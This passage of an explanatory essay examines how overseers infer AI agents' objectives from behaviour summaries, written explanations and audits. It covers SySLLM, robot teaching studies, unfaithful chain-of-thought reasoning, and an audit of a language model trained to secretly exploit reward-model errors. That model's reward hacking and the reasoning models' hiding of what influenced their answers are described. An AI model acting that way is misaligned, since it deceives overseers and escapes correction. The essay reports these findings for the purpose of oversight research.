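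Their program deals with this by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the mug's tilt hardly changes but its distance to the laptop ranges from a few centimetres to half a metre, the program infers that the teacher was probably paying attention to the tilt but not the laptop. A large variation for one feature may be small for another, so the program compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations, some of which took the feature into account and some of which ignored it. It then requests new demonstrations that focus on the feature in doubt.

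A behaviour summary could include a similar warning. If a car's clips showed steady speeds but widely varying gaps to cyclists, the summary could include a note so that the viewer would be careful about drawing conclusions from the gaps. However, the program can measure only features that somebody has listed. In simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, Merker and colleagues used a language model to cut the list to what a typical person would consider necessary for the task. That makes sense for a robot learning what people want, but an overseer checking for an unintended objective would have to keep the irrelevant features, because the agent might have learned to pursue one of them.

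In the user study, 12 people each taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first carried the mug along the path its current objective recommended. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two problems, one about people and one about the laptop.

After watching the robot, participants often misjudged which feature it had got wrong and focused on correcting a different one. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them said they had concentrated on it. There were only four features, and the researchers reminded participants of them before each condition. The comparison relies on what participants said they had emphasised, but it suggests that people can struggle to identify the fault even with a short list of features and a physical robot in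 front of them.

The effect on what the robot learned is less clear. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of reward among the test paths, naming the feature improved the robot's performance by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse (by 0.018 and 0.016). Much of this gain came from how the program weighted the demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, the program assumed that people had attended to it and gave more weight to that part of their demonstrations. Without this weighting, naming the feature also made performance worse, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

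Equal numbers of participants preferred being told the feature and watching the robot (five each), and two preferred no information. Some who preferred watching said it gave them a specific path to correct. The experiment also favoured the explanation, because the robot always named the right feature. If it had named the wrong one, the people who followed its advice most closely would presumably have given the least useful corrections.

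### How SySLLM turns recordings into text

When an agent's learned objective is unknown, a person or a program has to infer it before writing it down. In SySLLM, a system by Admoni and colleagues, a language model infers it from a text version of the agent's recordings.

The first step is to describe each moment of a run in words. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects, a program with fixed rules might write that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left, and then that it turns left. The researchers recorded 50 runs for each MiniGrid agent and stored the descriptions in order with the rewards. They gave all this to GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with instructions for writing a summary and a description of the task and its objectives.

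When recordings are too long for a language model's input, SySLLM divides them into parts, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries. It did this for Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Either stage can omit a rare event. If an agent attacked a villager once in five long games, the summary of that game might mention the attack, but the final summary might leave it out.

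Language models write something slightly different each time, so SySLLM generates several candidate summaries and chooses one. It converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and picks the one in the middle of the ranking. Admoni and colleagues intend this to avoid summaries that are too general or too unusual. The procedure protects against an odd candidate, but not against a mistake that most of the candidates share.

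One agent could see only a three-by-three window of squares, and its summary described it as following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. The summary of an agent that moved at random described it as opening and closing doors repeatedly and picking up keys without using them. Someone watching a handful of clips could easily miss these patterns.

### Checking the summaries against experts

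To check SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summary. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims. A SySLLM claim scored 1 if it matched a student's claim, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't.

Recall measures how much of what the experts noticed also appears in the SySLLM summary. If an expert made six claims, and the summary matched four fully and one in part, recall would be 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Precision measures how much of the SySLLM summary the experts' claims support. Recall averaged 0.840 and precision averaged 0.839. If each claim in the summary were either fully supported or unsupported, a precision of 0.839 would mean that about one in six was unsupported.

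Experts did not always notice the same things. For one agent that had learned to unlock a door, the summary covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's. The experts had watched only two minutes of video, so a claim they did not make could still have been true of the 50 runs. They all rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in the squares beside it.

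Admoni and colleagues also list the summaries' claims next to the agents' results. They put the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door beside its success rate of 93% and its average run of about 20 steps. Those figures show that the agent is good at the task, but an agent could do just as well without favouring the nearest key. Another agent had to get past a strip of lava, and they list the claim that it consistently jumps the gap next to a success rate of 100%. MiniGrid agents can only turn, walk forward and handle objects, and this one walked through an opening in the lava. The claim may be a loose paraphrase, but even a perfect success rate would not have exposed the error.

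Claims about an agent's motives are harder to check than claims about its movements. One summary stated that an agent opened the red door before the blue one, which anyone can verify from the recordings, and added that this was "optimizing reward accumulation". The prompt had already described the task's objective to the language model. The experts followed the same guidelines when writing their summaries, so they may also have relied on the intended objective. Their agreement with SySLLM is therefore weak evidence that either had discovered the agent's actual objective.

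Suppose SySLLM were given recordings of the CoinRun agent on its training levels and a prompt saying that the aim is to reach the coin. A summary saying that the agent avoids monsters and heads efficiently for the coin would fit every recording. An expert who watched the video would probably write the same, and the claim would count as correct. Leaving the objective out of the prompt would remove one source of this error, but the recordings would still be ambiguous.

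### What the 75.5% preferred

The user study had 192 participants and three agents, all in the world where the agent has to unlock a door. The wide-sighted agent could see a seven-by-seven area, the second was the short-sighted agent, and the third moved at random. In the first task, participants watched a two-minute video of the wide-sighted or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written SySLLM summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They rated the summary higher than the clips on all eight scales, and 75.5% said it reflected the agent's policy better.

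Participants had already watched the agent for two minutes before making this choice, so the text could add an interpretation, while the clips mostly showed them more of the same behaviour. One participant said that the agent seemed to turn at random in the video and that the summary explained why, but the participant could not tell whether the explanation was true. People may prefer a written account because it resolves their puzzlement, which a false explanation could do as well as a true one.

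In the second task, participants either read a text or watched a set of clips, then chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. Readers of the text were still more confident about the short-sighted agent. As with Ms. Pac-Man, preference and confidence were poor indicators of accuracy.

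Participants could match a summary to a video without knowing the agent's objective. The researchers gave none of the three agents an unintended objective, and the two trained agents differed in how far they could see. A test of whether people can infer objectives would need agents that look equally competent but have different objectives. It could use the four agents that Towers and colleagues trained, with written summaries replacing the explanations in their study.

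### Two ways to end up with the wrong idea

A reader can be wrong about an agent because the summary misdescribes it, or because she draws the wrong conclusion from a true summary. A better language model, or a closer check against the recordings, can make the summary more accurate, but neither will help a reader who can't tell what a true statement implies.

Suppose 90% of a company's summaries name the agent's objective correctly, and people who read a correct summary predict the agent's behaviour correctly 80% of the time. If readers of an incorrect summary always predict wrongly, 72% of predictions will be right. Making every summary correct would raise this to 80%, while readers who always predicted correctly from a correct summary would raise it to 90%. The company can't tell from the overall score of 72% which to work on. It could find out by testing people with summaries it knows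 are correct, and separately having someone check the ordinary summaries against recordings that the summary writer never saw.

A true summary can be misread if it is vague. "The robot avoids mud unless the detour is long" accurately describes the delivery robot, but a reader who considers four steps a short detour will wrongly expect it to go around a single patch. Adding that the robot treats a patch of mud as equal to three steps would prevent this mistake, though the reader would have to do some arithmetic for a scene with five patches and a charger. The number may also look more certain than it is. If the writer had estimated it from clips, the evidence might have supported anything between two and four steps.

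Disclosing the reward function removes most of the risk that the text misstates what the developers trained the agent to do. The reader then mainly has to work out what behaviour the reward function implies. But if the agent has learned a different objective, as the CoinRun agent did, even a reader who reasons correctly will predict its behaviour wrongly.

Clips let viewers notice that something doesn't fit, even if they can't explain it. Text often removes that chance because the writer has already decided what to mention. Putting a supporting recording next to each claim would help readers check it, and Admoni and colleagues suggest combining text with visual summaries in future work. Recordings that count against a claim would be even more useful to an overseer. If a summary writer had to look for a run in which the agent ignored the nearest key, it could less easily present a high success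 rate as evidence of how the agent chooses.

### Language models that explain themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own behaviour help people predict what it will do. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it instead answers that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions, even though both answers are correct.

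Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led people to wrong predictions. People did not reliably predict better from explanations they found more plausible. Developers who train a model to give explanations that people approve of could therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. A behaviour summary that people like could also be convincing without being accurate.

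Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal their motives to an overseer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a reader who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer. Both models are old now, and the rates may be different for current ones. The method is still useful because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer and could check the model's account against it.

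People also draw conclusions about a model from its answers alone. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants saw how a respondent had answered one question and judged whether the same respondent would get another right. Such judgements work fairly well for people, since someone who can solve a hard equation can usually add two numbers, but language models' abilities can be much less regular. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would have trusted them with, because their earlier answers had made people too confident.

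That study measured beliefs about ability, not objectives, but a similar habit might mislead an overseer about both. If a person refuses to falsify an invoice, her colleagues may reasonably conclude that she is honest and won't falsify a safety report either, but a language-model agent that refuses the first request might have learned only a narrow rule about invoices.

Programs can attempt the inference too. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In one of its scenarios, somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's choice of words depends on a weighted sum, much like the self-driving car's reward function:

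utility = w₁ × information conveyed + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made

The last term represents the speaker's wish to appear honest or kind. People who want to be both informative and kind tend to choose phrases such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues had language models choose from eight phrases in many such scenes, then inferred the weights from their choices.

The researchers had instructed some of the models to be informative, others to be kind and others to balance the two, so they could check whether the estimated weights moved in the right direction. The weights did, and they moved more than they do when people receive the same instructions. Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information and less to kindness. In smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting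 model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

The program successfully inferred trade-offs from behaviour, but under favourable conditions. Its formula covers three motives, and the instructions were about two of them. The program would probably rate a model that flattered users to keep them subscribing as kind, because the formula has no term for subscriptions. Picking a phrase from a list is also very different from the work of an agent that spends hours editing files and sending messages. Murthy and colleagues did not test whether a person reading the same answers would reach the program's conclusion.

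### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this didn't help the user. Reward models are programs that score answers, and developers often use them to train language models, but they sometimes favour the wrong things. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about these errors, and then trained it to exploit them. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

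Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could question the model and examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find the objective.

The result fits the sceptical view that behaviour alone is weak evidence of an agent's objective. Chocolate in a savoury dish is easy to notice once someone asks for the right recipe, but it looks like a quirk. The training documents supplied the idea that connects it to the other quirks. A written summary could describe the chocolate and a dozen other quirks accurately and still not help the reader find that idea.

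But only one team was restricted to questions, so differences in skill or luck could also explain its failure. All the teams were researchers who knew there was something to find, an advantage that someone reviewing a thousand mostly sound policies lacks.

The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had created the objective by adding documents that described the reward models' errors in plain language. An objective that arises by accident would leave less obvious evidence. Someone who audited the CoinRun agent's training levels would find thousands with the coin at the right-hand end, and would have to realise that this was a problem without any document about running to the right.
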